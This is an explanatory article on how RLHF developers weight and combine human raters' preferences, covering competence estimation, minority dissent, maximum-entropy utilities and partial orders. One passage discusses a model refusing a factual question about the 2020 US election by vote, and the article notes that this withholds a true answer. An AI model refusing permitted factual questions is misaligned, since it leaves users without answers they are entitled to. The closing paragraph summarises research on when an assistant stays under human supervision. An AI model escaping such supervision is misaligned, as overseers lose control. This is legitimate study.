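Including everyone affected is the most defensible starting point, because it includes the tenant. It is also the hardest to apply, because who is affected depends on what the model does, which depends on the reward. A wide population also brings back the problem of dilution. Most people in a random sample have nothing to do with any particular letter, so people with weak preferences could outvote the tenant, who has a strong one, just as the 90% outvoted the 10%. A developer who wants to include everyone affected therefore needs to measure how much each person has at stake, or ask different people about different prompts.

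The later paper *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* warns that setting weights and floors concentrates power in whoever sets them, and leaves the question of who should set them to governance. Padmakumar and colleagues question whether one model should try to represent everybody, and see more promise in models for particular people or communities. Ali and colleagues argue that judgements of safety change over time, so developers should regularly check which groups dominate their data. Outsiders cannot check this for a dataset like Anthropic's, because its labels cannot be traced to the people who gave them.

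## Should some raters count for more than others?

Reweighting to population shares gives any two people from the same group the same weight. A developer may also want to give more weight to raters whose judgements are better, such as a pharmacist who disagrees with a student about a drug dose. In one well-defined case, a formula gives the best weights.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose one of two responses is correct, and both are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. Rater *i* picks the correct response with probability *pᵢ*, and the raters' errors are independent.

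If *A* is correct, the probability of the votes is the product of *pᵢ* for everyone who chose *A* and 1 − *pᵢ* for everyone who chose *B*. If *B* is correct, the two factors change places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that *A* is correct, and taking logarithms turns the result into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ correct} \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \text{ correct} \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_{i \text{ chose } A} w_i \;-\; \sum_{i \text{ chose } B} w_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

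The best decision rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is the log-odds of that rater being right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The stronger rater therefore outvotes five of the weaker raters, whose combined weight is 2.03, but loses to six, whose combined weight is 2.43. On a panel of one 90% rater and five 60% raters, the weighted vote always follows the best rater and is right 90% of the time. An equal vote, with ties settled by a coin, is right only 77% of the time.

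A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for *A* counts as evidence for *B*. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes the optimal weights as potentially problematic in real life and bounds them.

Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption. If the five weaker raters all took their answer from the same web page, their votes contain only as much information as one vote, but the formula counts them as five independent votes.

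The formula also needs accurate values of *pᵢ*. A rater who gets all ten test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. When there are few test questions, a more cautious weight is the estimated accuracy minus one half. With estimates of 90% and 60%, the weights are 0.4 and 0.1, so the best rater can outvote only three of the others. Another remedy is to start from a prior belief that every accuracy is equally likely, in which case the same ten correct answers give a weight of log 11, or 2.40.

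### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Many platforms test raters on questions with known answers, but Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, point out that such questions are often unavailable or expensive. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the answers and the raters' accuracies together. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips, describes it as a loop:

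1. Estimate the correct answer to each question from the raters' labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate each rater's error rate.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates settle.

Suppose three raters, X, Y and Z, judge 100 pairs. They all agree on 60. X disagrees with the other two on five pairs, Y on ten and Z on 25. X therefore agrees with the majority 95% of the time, Y 90% and Z 75%. If those rates are taken as the raters' accuracies, Y and Z are more likely to be right than X on the five pairs where X stands alone, but only by 59% to 41%. Re-estimating the accuracies with those probabilities raises X's and lowers the other two, and by the third round X is more likely to be right on those five pairs. The estimates settle at 98% for X, 86% for Y and 71% for Z.

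The procedure only had information about which raters agreed with each other. X agreed with each of the others more often than they agreed among themselves. If raters' errors are independent, the best explanation is that X makes very few errors.

Dawid and Skene's full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible correct answer. *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out the two-label version, which can represent a rater who reliably recognises harmful responses but also marks many harmless ones as harmful.

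For preference data, the unknowns are scores instead of correct labels. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier model, Crowd-BT, in which a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with some fixed probability and otherwise follows it in reverse. Their own model multiplies the score gap by the rater's competence *c*:

$$P(y \succ z \mid \text{rater } s) = \sigma\big(c_s\,[r(y) - r(z)]\big)$$

A competence of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0 gives random choices, and −1 gives a rater who reverses every preference. The models differ on easy questions. A Crowd-BT rater with a probability of 0.8 picks the better item at most 80% of the time, however obvious the answer. A rater with a competence of 0.5 picks it 88% of the time when the items' scores differ by 4 and 98% when they differ by 8.

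Fitting this model also involves a loop:

1. Guess every score and every competence.
2. For each comparison, let *d* be the score of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, and calculate κ = tanh(*cd*/2)/(2*cd*). This is 1/4 when the model considers the pair a toss-up, and smaller when it is more certain.
3. Holding the scores fixed, set each rater's competence to Σ*d* / (2Σκ*d*²), summed over that rater's comparisons. Raters who usually choose the higher-scoring item get a positive value.
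4. Holding the competences fixed, solve a set of linear equations for the scores. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 until both settle, then return to step 2.

Reversing the sign of every score and every rater's competence leaves all the predictions unchanged. The choices alone are therefore not enough to tell whether most raters are competent or most tend to prefer the worse option. Telling these cases apart requires something more, such as an assumption that most people are competent.

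Weighting raters by estimated competence may make little difference when the workforce has been carefully screened. In a real dataset where 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older, the plain Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and Shejole and colleagues' method 79.2%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed obvious questions. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the pool, the plain model got much worse, while the methods that estimate competence held up best.

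### Putting the weights into training

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate raters' expertise while training the language model itself. For a question *x* with *K* possible labels, they assume that rater *i* gives label *y* with probability

$$e_i\,P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-e_i}{K}$$

where *P*_θ is the model's own prediction and *eᵢ* is the rater's expertise, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts both to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

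Suppose a rater picks one of four labels, and the model gives that label a probability of 5%. If the rater's expertise is 0.9, the label has 64% of its normal influence on the model's prediction. At an expertise of 0.1, this falls to 2%, because the formula attributes nearly all such labels to guessing.

The method did well when raters varied a lot in quality. One test used Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not. With one label per comment, a medium-sized model reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. But Ghiasvand and colleagues had chosen the 150 workers who agreed most with the answer key and the 150 who agreed least, out of 4,048, which exaggerates the usual differences between raters. On a set of emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality, the method gained at most 0.4 points.

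Five other tests used simulated raters. In one, a rater with 90% accuracy and two with 10% accuracy all labelled the same four-choice questions. The new method reached 56.6%, ordinary training 44.9%, majority voting 43.0%, and Dawid and Skene's method 19.4%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The two inaccurate raters had pulled the Dawid and Skene estimates towards the wrong consensus. The new method probably avoided this because the language model already contained some information about the answers. On questions of value, the same mechanism could favour raters whose judgements match the model's existing biases.

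All nine datasets have correct labels, and none contains preferences. The method is also weakest when there are only two options, as in a preference comparison. On a two-choice dataset, it estimated the expertise of a rater who was 90% accurate at only 0.28.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do use preference data. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie, and apply Dawid and Skene's method to infer it along with each rater's reliability. They drop the inferred ties. They then give each remaining comparison a weight based on how strongly reliable raters agree:

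$$\text{weight} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh(s/\lambda)\big), \qquad s = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Here *q* is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, leaving out raters who called a tie, and λ controls how sharply the weights differ. With five equally reliable raters and λ = 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and an AI judge compared its answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. After an adjustment for length, the trained model's win rate was:

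| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% |
| With agreement weights only | 35.8% |
| With inferred preferences only | 37.5% |
| With both | 38.3% |

Most of the gain came from the inferred preferences, which raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so the method works partly by discarding comparisons on which people disagree. That may well improve general quality, which the benchmark measures, but its scores would not show whether a minority's preferences had disappeared.

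Huang and colleagues also found gains on a second dataset, HelpSteer2. The dataset does not identify its raters, so they treated each position in the list of scores as if it were one person. If the same position contains scores from several people, these gains are poor evidence that the improvement comes from finding reliable individuals.

### When dissent looks like incompetence

Weighting raters by how often they agree with others can penalise them for having different values, because both mistakes and different values lower agreement. Suppose 100 raters judge every pair of answers in a dataset. On half the pairs, they all prefer the same answer, such as the one without a factual error. On the other half, 70 raters prefer a blunt answer and 30 prefer a cautious one. Each rater chooses the answer they prefer 95% of the time and chooses the other by mistake 5% of the time.

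Dawid and Skene's method, with one accuracy per rater, treats the majority's choices as the correct answers. The 70 are then right 95% of the time and get a weight of 2.94. The 30 are right on 95% of the shared pairs and 5% of the contested ones, which averages 50%, so their weight is zero even on the shared pairs, where they are as accurate as the 70. If 60% of the pairs were contested, their accuracy would be 41% and their weight −0.36, so the method would count their votes in reverse.

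Weighting the labels this way raises the share for blunt answers on contested pairs from 68% to 95%. The policy would then write cautious answers 5% of the time instead of 32%, assuming a drift penalty coefficient of 1 and a starting model that writes both kinds equally often. Nothing in the data shows that the 70 are right. If the group sizes had been swapped, the same procedure would have rated the other group as competent.

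The majority wins under equal votes too, but weighting raters by their agreement with others also reduces the minority's share of the pooled data and its influence on questions that nobody disputes.

*NUTMEG* (2025) found that as a minority group's true labels diverged from the majority's, standard models of rater competence recovered the minority's labels less accurately but stayed accurate for the majority. *NUTMEG* instead infers a separate set of labels for each group, along with each rater's competence. It can therefore give a careless minority rater less weight without also reducing the weight of the whole group. To use the method, a developer must know which group each rater belongs to.

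### Raters who disagree with themselves

A developer can also repeat questions to test whether each rater answers consistently. In the example, members of both groups would give the same answer again about 90% of the time, while someone who clicked at random would do so half the time. Agreement weights give both the random clicker and a member of the minority a weight of zero, but weights based on repeated questions would give the minority member more weight than the random clicker.

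Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should run such tests before deciding how to combine raters, because many answers may not express a preference at all. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A *non-attitude* comes from someone who has no preference but has to answer anyway.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the person forms on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind.
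- A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the task, such as a confusing instruction.
- A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

Researchers can test a rater's consistency by repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or comparing the rater's answers to different items about the same value. None of these tests detects raters who understand a word differently from each other. For example, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean comforting can both be perfectly consistent.

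In PRISM, the collection of conversations about values, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person scored an identical exchange twice and changed the score by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The classification relies on their reading of each exchange, so the proportions are rough.

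The same study also used PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. On pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

It is less clear how much these inconsistencies change the final labels. Ghafouri and colleagues state that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they simulate panels of five and report 17 reversals when only the more consistent half of raters vote, and 11 when only the less consistent half do. The 18.6% figure may combine the two. Small panels also reach different verdicts by chance, so a comparison with randomly chosen halves would help show how much of the change comes from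 filtering.

The filter also works without repeated questions. It divides the variance of a person's scores within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected for random sets of that person's scores. Someone who gives 5 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a pupil's personal details will look inconsistent, though the two scores make sense together. Raters who count as consistent on this measure scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the others therefore makes the labels stricter, and may remove the people who draw the finest distinctions.

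Filtering out inconsistent raters would probably not exclude any one demographic group, because age, politics, ethnicity and other traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

How consistently a rater answers repeated questions is a sounder basis for weights. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which adds about 5% to the cost. A low score doesn't always mean carelessness, because a careful rater who finds two responses equally good will also switch between them. A high score shows that a rater is consistent but not that they are correct, since people can hold mistaken beliefs, for example about drug doses, for years.

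### Experts and lay raters

A developer could hire people with relevant qualifications if consistency does not establish expertise. There is little direct evidence on whether their preferences make better training data. MultiPref's raters include both domain experts and ordinary raters, so it could be used to compare the two groups, but Huang and colleagues analyse the reliability scores of all 227 raters together.

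Agreement with the majority is a poor way to identify experts. Suppose a doctor and four lay raters judge 100 medical answers. The doctor judges them all correctly, but the lay raters share a misconception that makes them misjudge 20. Each lay rater matches the majority every time and the doctor matches it 80% of the time, so the only rater who made no mistakes gets the lowest score. The labels look much the same whether dissenters know more, as the doctor does, or want something else, as in the example of blunt and cautious answers. Test questions with answers written by other specialists would identify the doctor, but no such test could show who is right about bluntness.

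### What the raters are there to do

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers cannot sensibly choose raters, check their work or combine their judgements without deciding why those judgements matter. He distinguishes three roles the judgements could play.

Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI selected its raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. The log-odds rule suits extension because the correct answer is whatever the designers would have said.

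Under *evidence*, raters help the designers find something out. If it is a fact about the world, knowledgeable raters should count for more. For a fact about a community, such as how many people would find a joke offensive, the usual method is to ask a representative sample and keep the percentages, although a few people may be unusually good at judging what others think.

On the *authority* view, raters have a right to decide because they represent the public, so being correct more often doesn't entitle a rater to more weight. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature and argues that they should be a random or representative sample. Removing those who disagree with the designers would destroy the independence that gives the group its legitimacy.

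Coyne matches the roles to tasks, and each match implies a different answer about weights:

| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | Who should count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Is this drug dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject |
| Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | Evidence about a community | Nobody, if the sample is representative |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence | People who best predict the designers' choice |
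| Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | Authority | Nobody |

The last row is the most debatable. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer but wants democratic input on whether to refuse. If the vote favoured refusal, the model would withhold a true answer from everyone who asks.

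Confusing the roles can also mislead the public. If a company drops raters who disagree with its staff and then says that ordinary people chose its model's values, it appears to share responsibility for decisions it made itself. Coyne adds that vague instructions confuse the raters too. OpenAI asked its raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves unclear whether they should apply company policy, their own views or the community's.

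### Expertise on facts, equal votes on values

One reply to the objection about minorities is to weight each rater separately for each subject. Ghiasvand and colleagues extend their method to do this by learning an expertise value for every combination of rater and task. They simulated three raters, each 90% accurate on one of three question sets and 10% accurate on the others. Their largest model scored 61.4% with these weights and 54.9% without them.

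Estimating separate weights takes many labels. If a rater whose true accuracy is 80% answers 60 test questions, the estimate of that accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points. If those questions are split evenly across 12 subjects, the standard error for each subject is about 18 points.

Separate weights for each subject also fail to protect a minority if they are still based on agreement between raters. In the example of blunt and cautious answers, the 30 raters would regain their full weight of 2.94 on the shared pairs. On the contested pairs, their accuracy would be 5% and their weight −2.94, so every vote they cast for a cautious answer would count as a vote for a blunt one. These weights help only if the developer first decides which subjects have correct answers.

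A more promising reply is to weight raters by expertise on facts and give everyone an equal vote on values. This requires separate questions, because a label that only records which medical answer is better overall mixes accuracy with taste. Under the log-odds rule, a doctor with 90% accuracy would count as much as 5.4 lay raters with 60% accuracy, even on how blunt an answer should be. The developer could instead ask the doctors whether each response contains a dangerous error, then ask a representative sample which of the remaining responses they prefer. Coyne recommends a similar division, with a separate process for each quality, and acknowledges that it costs more.

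Some questions involve both facts and values. Whether a response is harmful depends partly on how likely it is to help someone cause damage, which specialists can estimate, and partly on how much risk is acceptable in return for useful information, which they have no special authority to decide. Coyne also leaves open how to combine the separate results. If the developer adds them up, a charming response that gives the wrong dose can still score highest. Rejecting every response with a dangerous error would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how small a danger is enough to reject a response. That is also a question of values, so the doctors should not decide it alone.

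## Could the target be the least committed utility function that fits the evidence?

Suppose raters agree that response *A* is better than *B*, *B* than *C*, and *C* than *D*, but nobody has said by how much. A developer who wants to train on utilities still has to assign a number to each response, and infinitely many assignments fit that ranking. One option is to choose the numbers that assume as little as possible beyond what the raters have shown.

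Decision analysts faced this problem before AI developers did. In *Maximum Entropy Utility*, Abbas (2006) proposed a general method for people who can rank their options but cannot or will not say how much each is worth. He also intended it for groups that agree on a ranking but not on utilities.

### Equal steps

Abbas gives the worst option a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The steps between neighbouring options in the ranking are then never negative and add up to one, just as probabilities do. He measures how evenly they divide the scale with Shannon's entropy, which for *K* options is

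$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \Delta_i \log \Delta_i$$

where Δ*ᵢ* is the size of step *i*. The maximum-entropy utility function is the one with the highest *H* among all those that fit the evidence.

If the evidence is only a ranking, *H* is highest when all the steps are equal, so *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An earlier paper, Abbas's *An Information Theory For Preferences*, calls this the principle of insufficient preference. It adapts Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them.

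Further evidence adds constraints. If the raters would rather have *B* for certain than an 80% chance of *A* and a 20% chance of *D*, then *B* must be worth at least 0.8. The step from *B* up to *A* can be no larger than 0.2, and the other two steps share the remaining 0.8 equally, which gives utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. If the raters had only preferred *B* to an even chance of *A* and *D*, *B* would need to be worth at least 0.5. Equal steps already satisfy that, so the steps would stay equal.

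Abbas illustrates this with an imaginary investor whose deals pay between nothing and $1 million. An observer who knows only that range starts by estimating the investor's utility function as a straight line. Three observed choices between gambles each add a constraint, and the estimate bends towards the investor's true utility curve. RLHF raters choose between finished responses instead of gambles, so their choices would only establish a ranking. The method would leave equal utility gaps between adjacent responses in that ranking, however many comparisons the developer collected.

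The earlier paper also defends using entropy rather than other measures of evenness. It borrows Shore and Johnson's argument that different correct ways of solving the same problem should give the same answer. Only entropy, or a measure with the same maximum, meets the four conditions they derive from this principle. The argument supports using entropy once a developer has decided what to spread evenly, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose the steps.

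### Even steps, even probabilities or even values

A developer could instead spread probability evenly over every utility function that fits the evidence, or keep the utilities themselves as equal as possible. The three approaches give different numbers:

| What the developer keeps even | Ranking alone (*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*) | *B* also worth at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1, 0.80, 0.40, 0 |
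| Probability over utility functions (averages shown) | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1, 0.90, 0.45, 0 |
| Utilities, adding up to 1 | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |

Abbas justifies equal steps by pointing out that, given only a ranking, they match the average of the uniform probability distribution. But the distribution also captures uncertainty, giving *B*'s utility a standard deviation of 0.24 around its average of 0.67. With the extra constraint, even the average no longer matches. *B*'s utility can then be anywhere from 0.8 to 1 and averages 0.90 under the uniform distribution, while the maximum-entropy utility function sets it to 0.8, the lowest value allowed.

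An equivocal utility function keeps the utilities themselves even, favouring one response over another only as far as the evidence requires. Wang (2024), in *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information*, uses this form to combine experts' rankings. Wang makes the utilities add up to one and, if nobody supplies a preferred shape for them, maximises their entropy instead of that of the steps. A ranking alone then leaves all four options at 0.25, because Wang reads it as "at least as good as", which permits ties. The preference for *B* over a gamble changes nothing either, since someone who valued all four equally would also accept *B*. If the raters said that *A* was worth at least twice as much as *B*, the utilities would become 0.4 for *A* and 0.2 for each of the others.

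The choice matters in training. Suppose a policy starts out writing all four responses equally often, and the drift penalty coefficient is 0.1. If the reward has equal steps, the trained policy writes *A* 28 times as often as *B*, though nobody said *A* was much better. An equivocal reward leaves the policy unchanged, even though everyone agreed that *D* was the worst. The developer could require a minimum reward gap wherever raters agree, but would have to choose its size without evidence.

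### From beliefs to values

The philosopher Jon Williamson has developed a similar principle for beliefs. In *Objective Bayesianism*, Williamson sets out three norms for how strongly a person should believe things:

- *Structure*: degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.
- *Evidence*: if the evidence establishes that the true chances lie in some set, a person's beliefs should lie in the convex hull of that set, which contains its members and every weighted average of them.
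- *Equivocation*: beliefs should otherwise stay as even as possible, and come close to 0 or 1 only when the other two norms force them to.

Suppose a forecaster learns that the chance of rain is either 20% or 90%, but not which. The convex hull of these chances runs from 20% to 90%, and the most even belief within it is 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether to adopt that belief. *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian* (2015) argues for spreading belief evenly over hypotheses about the chances instead, which here would mean giving 20% and 90% equal weight, for a belief of 55%. *Invariant Equivocation* (2017) describes the disagreement as one about what to maximise the entropy of. The same choice arises with utilities, between one even function and an even distribution over functions.

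No published method appears to train an AI model on an equivocal utility function, so applying the norms to values is a reconstruction. Each rater's utilities would be non-negative and add up to one. The target would have to lie in the convex hull of the raters' utility functions, and the developer would choose the candidate with the highest entropy.

In *Deliberation, Judgement and the Nature of Evidence* (2015), Williamson treats beliefs and values differently. He argues that a group should pool its members' evidence and then form a belief, instead of averaging the beliefs they already hold. Suppose everyone in a group is blindly optimistic that a football team will win. Averaging their beliefs would commit the group to that optimism. Pooling their evidence would reveal that they have none, and an objective Bayesian would put the team's chances at about one half. For utilities, however,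 Williamson says only that the group should aggregate them.

There is good reason to treat preferences differently from beliefs. An optimistic fan's belief is poor evidence about a football match, but a rater's preference is direct evidence of what that rater wants. Ten people who want a gentler answer may well give a developer more reason to provide it than one person does, even though ten fans with no information give the group no more reason to expect a win than one fan does.

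### Two raters

Suppose one rater values *A*, *B* and *C* at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another values them at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Averaging gives 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, so *A* ranks highest.

The equivocal target can be any mixture of the two. If the first rater has weight *w*, the mixture is

$$u_w = (0.1 + 0.6w,\;\; 0.3 - 0.1w,\;\; 0.6 - 0.5w)$$

Its entropy is highest when *w* is about 0.43, which gives utilities of roughly 0.36, 0.26 and 0.38, so *C* ranks first. The second rater gets more weight because their utilities are closer to equal.

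That is a weak reason to choose *C*. The average has an entropy of 1.081 and the winning mixture has 1.084, out of a maximum of 1.099 for three options. Nothing either rater said favours the winning mixture over the average. The target does at least give *C* only slightly more utility than *A*. With a drift penalty coefficient of 0.1, a policy that started out writing *A* and *C* equally often would end up writing *C* only 1.3 times as often as *A*.

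Exaggerating would hurt the first rater here. If they claimed to value the responses at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, *A* would fall to 0.35 and *C* would rise to 0.43, because balancing a more lopsided opinion takes more of the other rater's opinion. Other false reports could still help the first rater, so the method does not rule out manipulation.

### What happens when more people agree

If eight more people with the first rater's values join the panel, the average becomes 0.64, 0.21 and 0.15, a clear win for *A*. The equivocal target doesn't change, because it depends only on which utility functions are present, and the new raters add no new ones. *C* still wins, although nine of the ten raters like it least.

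One advantage of this method is that a rater who labels twice as many items, or a group that the developer has over-recruited, gains no extra influence. But it achieves this by ignoring how many labels or raters support each preference, even when a representative sample measures that support correctly. It also protects small groups whether or not they have anything at stake.

One unusual rater can even make the reward equal for every response. Suppose 1,000 people share the first rater's values, one person has the second rater's, and one more values *B* at 0.9 and the other responses at 0.05 each. The convex hull of these three utility functions contains the one that gives every response one third, so that becomes the target. This becomes more likely as raters become more varied, and a large and diverse panel could leave the policy with nothing to learn. Only unanimous preferences are guaranteed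 to be preserved, because if every rater values one response more than another, that response also has higher utility in every mixture of their utility functions.

A developer could avoid this by treating the raters as evidence about a population's average. Suppose 90 of 100 randomly chosen raters have the first rater's values and ten have the second's. A standard 95% margin of error puts the first group's share of the population between about 84% and 96%. The most even target in that range gives *A* 0.60, *B* 0.22 and *C* 0.18, so *A* wins. With more raters, the range narrows and the target approaches the ordinary average. This version is more representative, but it mainly makes the reward more cautious when the sample is small. Like averaging, it also needs a common scale of utility.

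### Evenness depends on the list and the scale

The size of equal steps depends on which responses are in the list. Suppose the language model writes *B′*, a near-copy of *B* that raters find very slightly worse. The ranking is now *A*, *B*, *B′*, *C*, *D*, and the utilities become 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. *B* and *B′* are almost identical, but their utilities differ by a quarter of the scale. With a drift penalty coefficient of 0.1, a policy that began by writing them equally often would end up writing *B* 12 times as often as *B′*.

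A continuous scale has the same problem. Suppose raters prefer longer answers, and the answers run from 100 to 900 words. Abbas's method draws a straight line from a utility of 0 at 100 words to 1 at 900, so 300 words has a utility of 0.25. If the developer measured length on a logarithmic scale, 300 words would lie halfway along it and have a utility of 0.5. Abbas's earlier paper mentions a standard "uninformative" distribution that produces this logarithmic curve, so two reasonable ways of assuming nothing lead to different utilities.

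Abbas offers a more general method, minimum cross-entropy, which can deal with both problems. The developer supplies reference steps *qᵢ* and chooses the utilities that depart from them least, by minimising

$$\sum_i \Delta_i \log\frac{\Delta_i}{q_i}$$

A reference with only a tiny step between *B* and *B′* would keep their utilities close. But when the only other evidence is a ranking, the least committed utility function is the reference itself, so whoever chose the reference has chosen the utilities. Similarly, when a developer reduces the weight of near-copies, whoever defines similarity decides the winner.

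Choosing equal steps can also make a developer ignore evidence. Suppose the raters add that the step from *B* to *A* is at least as large as the step from *C* to *B*, which is at least as large as the step from *D* to *C*. Equal steps satisfy both comparisons, so the maximum-entropy utilities stay the same. *Some Notes on Maximum Entropy Utility* (2019) regards this as a failure and proposes using the centre of the region of utilities that the evidence allows instead. In this example, the centre gives 1, 0.39, 0.11 and 0, which is also the average over all the utility functions that fit.

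On a strict reading, the raters' statements add nothing to equal steps. But people rarely say that one gap is at least as large as another unless they think it is larger. The centre is therefore probably a better guess at what they mean, although it commits the developer to more than the raters said.

### When the constraints contradict each other

Abbas assumes a complete and transitive ranking. He considers this reasonable for sums of money, since most people prefer more to less, but raters' judgements of text may not form such a ranking.

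If the majority preferences among *A*, *B* and *C* form a Condorcet cycle, they don't rank the responses, so there are no steps between ranks to measure. An equivocal utility function still exists if ties are allowed, but it must give each response a utility of one third. A developer could drop a constraint or penalise violations of it, but would need some other reason to choose which majority to override.

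Maximising entropy can handle the circle if it is applied to rankings instead of utilities. *Utility function estimation* (Dionisio and Reis, 2007) describes a method by La Mura that maximises the entropy of a person's preference ordering. Applied to a group, this could mean finding the most even distribution over possible rankings that reproduces the preference shares. If each majority in the circle is two-thirds, only one distribution fits. It gives a third of the probability to each of the rankings *A*, *B*, *C*; *B*, *C*, *A*; and *C*, *A*, *B*, which are those of Condorcet's three raters. This distribution describes the disagreement, but the developer still has to decide what the policy should write.

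### An even reward is not a cautious one

Suppose a user asks about a drug dose, and the model can give a detailed answer or refer the user to a pharmacist. One group of raters values the detailed answer at 0.6 and the referral at 0.4. Another group considers the risk unacceptable and values them at 0 and 1. Weighting the first group five to one over the second makes both responses worth 0.5, so this mixture is the equivocal target. The reward then has no effect, so a starting model that gives the detailed answer 90% of the time will keep doing so.

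A cautious developer would care more about the size of a possible mistake. Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does this directly. The regret of a response *y* under a utility function *u* is how far it falls short of the best response available. The rule picks the response whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{y}\;\max_{u}\;\Big[\max_{z} u(z) - u(y)\Big]$$

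The detailed answer's largest regret is 1, under the second group's utilities. The referral's largest regret is 0.2, under the first group's utilities, so the rule picks the referral.

For the two raters who disagree about *A*, *B* and *C*, the largest regret is 0.5 for *A*, 0.5 for *B* and 0.6 for *C*, so the rule excludes *C*, which scores highest under the equivocal target. A policy that can mix responses does better by writing *A* 55% of the time and *C* 45%, which limits both raters' expected regret to 0.27.

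Minimax regret has some of the same weaknesses as equivocation. It ignores how many people hold each view, so one extreme rater can determine the outcome. It also depends on which responses are compared. Without *C*, the largest regrets of *A* and *B* would be 0.2 and 0.5, so *A* would win instead of tying. The utility scale also limits how cautious the method can be. If utilities must lie between 0 and 1, a response that might kill someone can score no lower than one that a rater finds useless.

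### Leaving some comparisons open

All these methods assume that every response should get a number. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues against this for systems that make high-stakes decisions. He proposes a partial order, in which one outcome can rank above another, tie with it, or be left unranked against it. He distinguishes people who are torn between two outcomes from people who don't know which is better and people who don't mind which happens.

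Eckersley starts from proofs in population ethics in which several appealing principles together rank outcomes in a circle. He shows that at least two of the comparisons must be left open to break the circle. If *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, transitivity puts *A* above *C*, so the comparison of *C* with *A* cannot be the only one left open. A developer could, for example, keep *A* above *B* and leave *C* unranked against both.

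He also considers an AI system that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. He proves that when *n* comparisons form a cycle, at least one must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being reversed. With three comparisons this lower bound is one third, the same as the share of Condorcet's raters who disagree with each majority.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies the idea to raters. A rater who cannot compare two responses but has to pick one may choose at random, then choose differently the next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a rater will look irrational to a system that assumes complete preferences, even if the rater's real preferences are sensible. This matters for safety in their model, where an AI assistant can either act or defer to a human. The assistant always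 defers to a human it considers fully rational. If the human seems less than rational, the assistant remains under supervision only if it also accounts for its own uncertainty about what the human wants.

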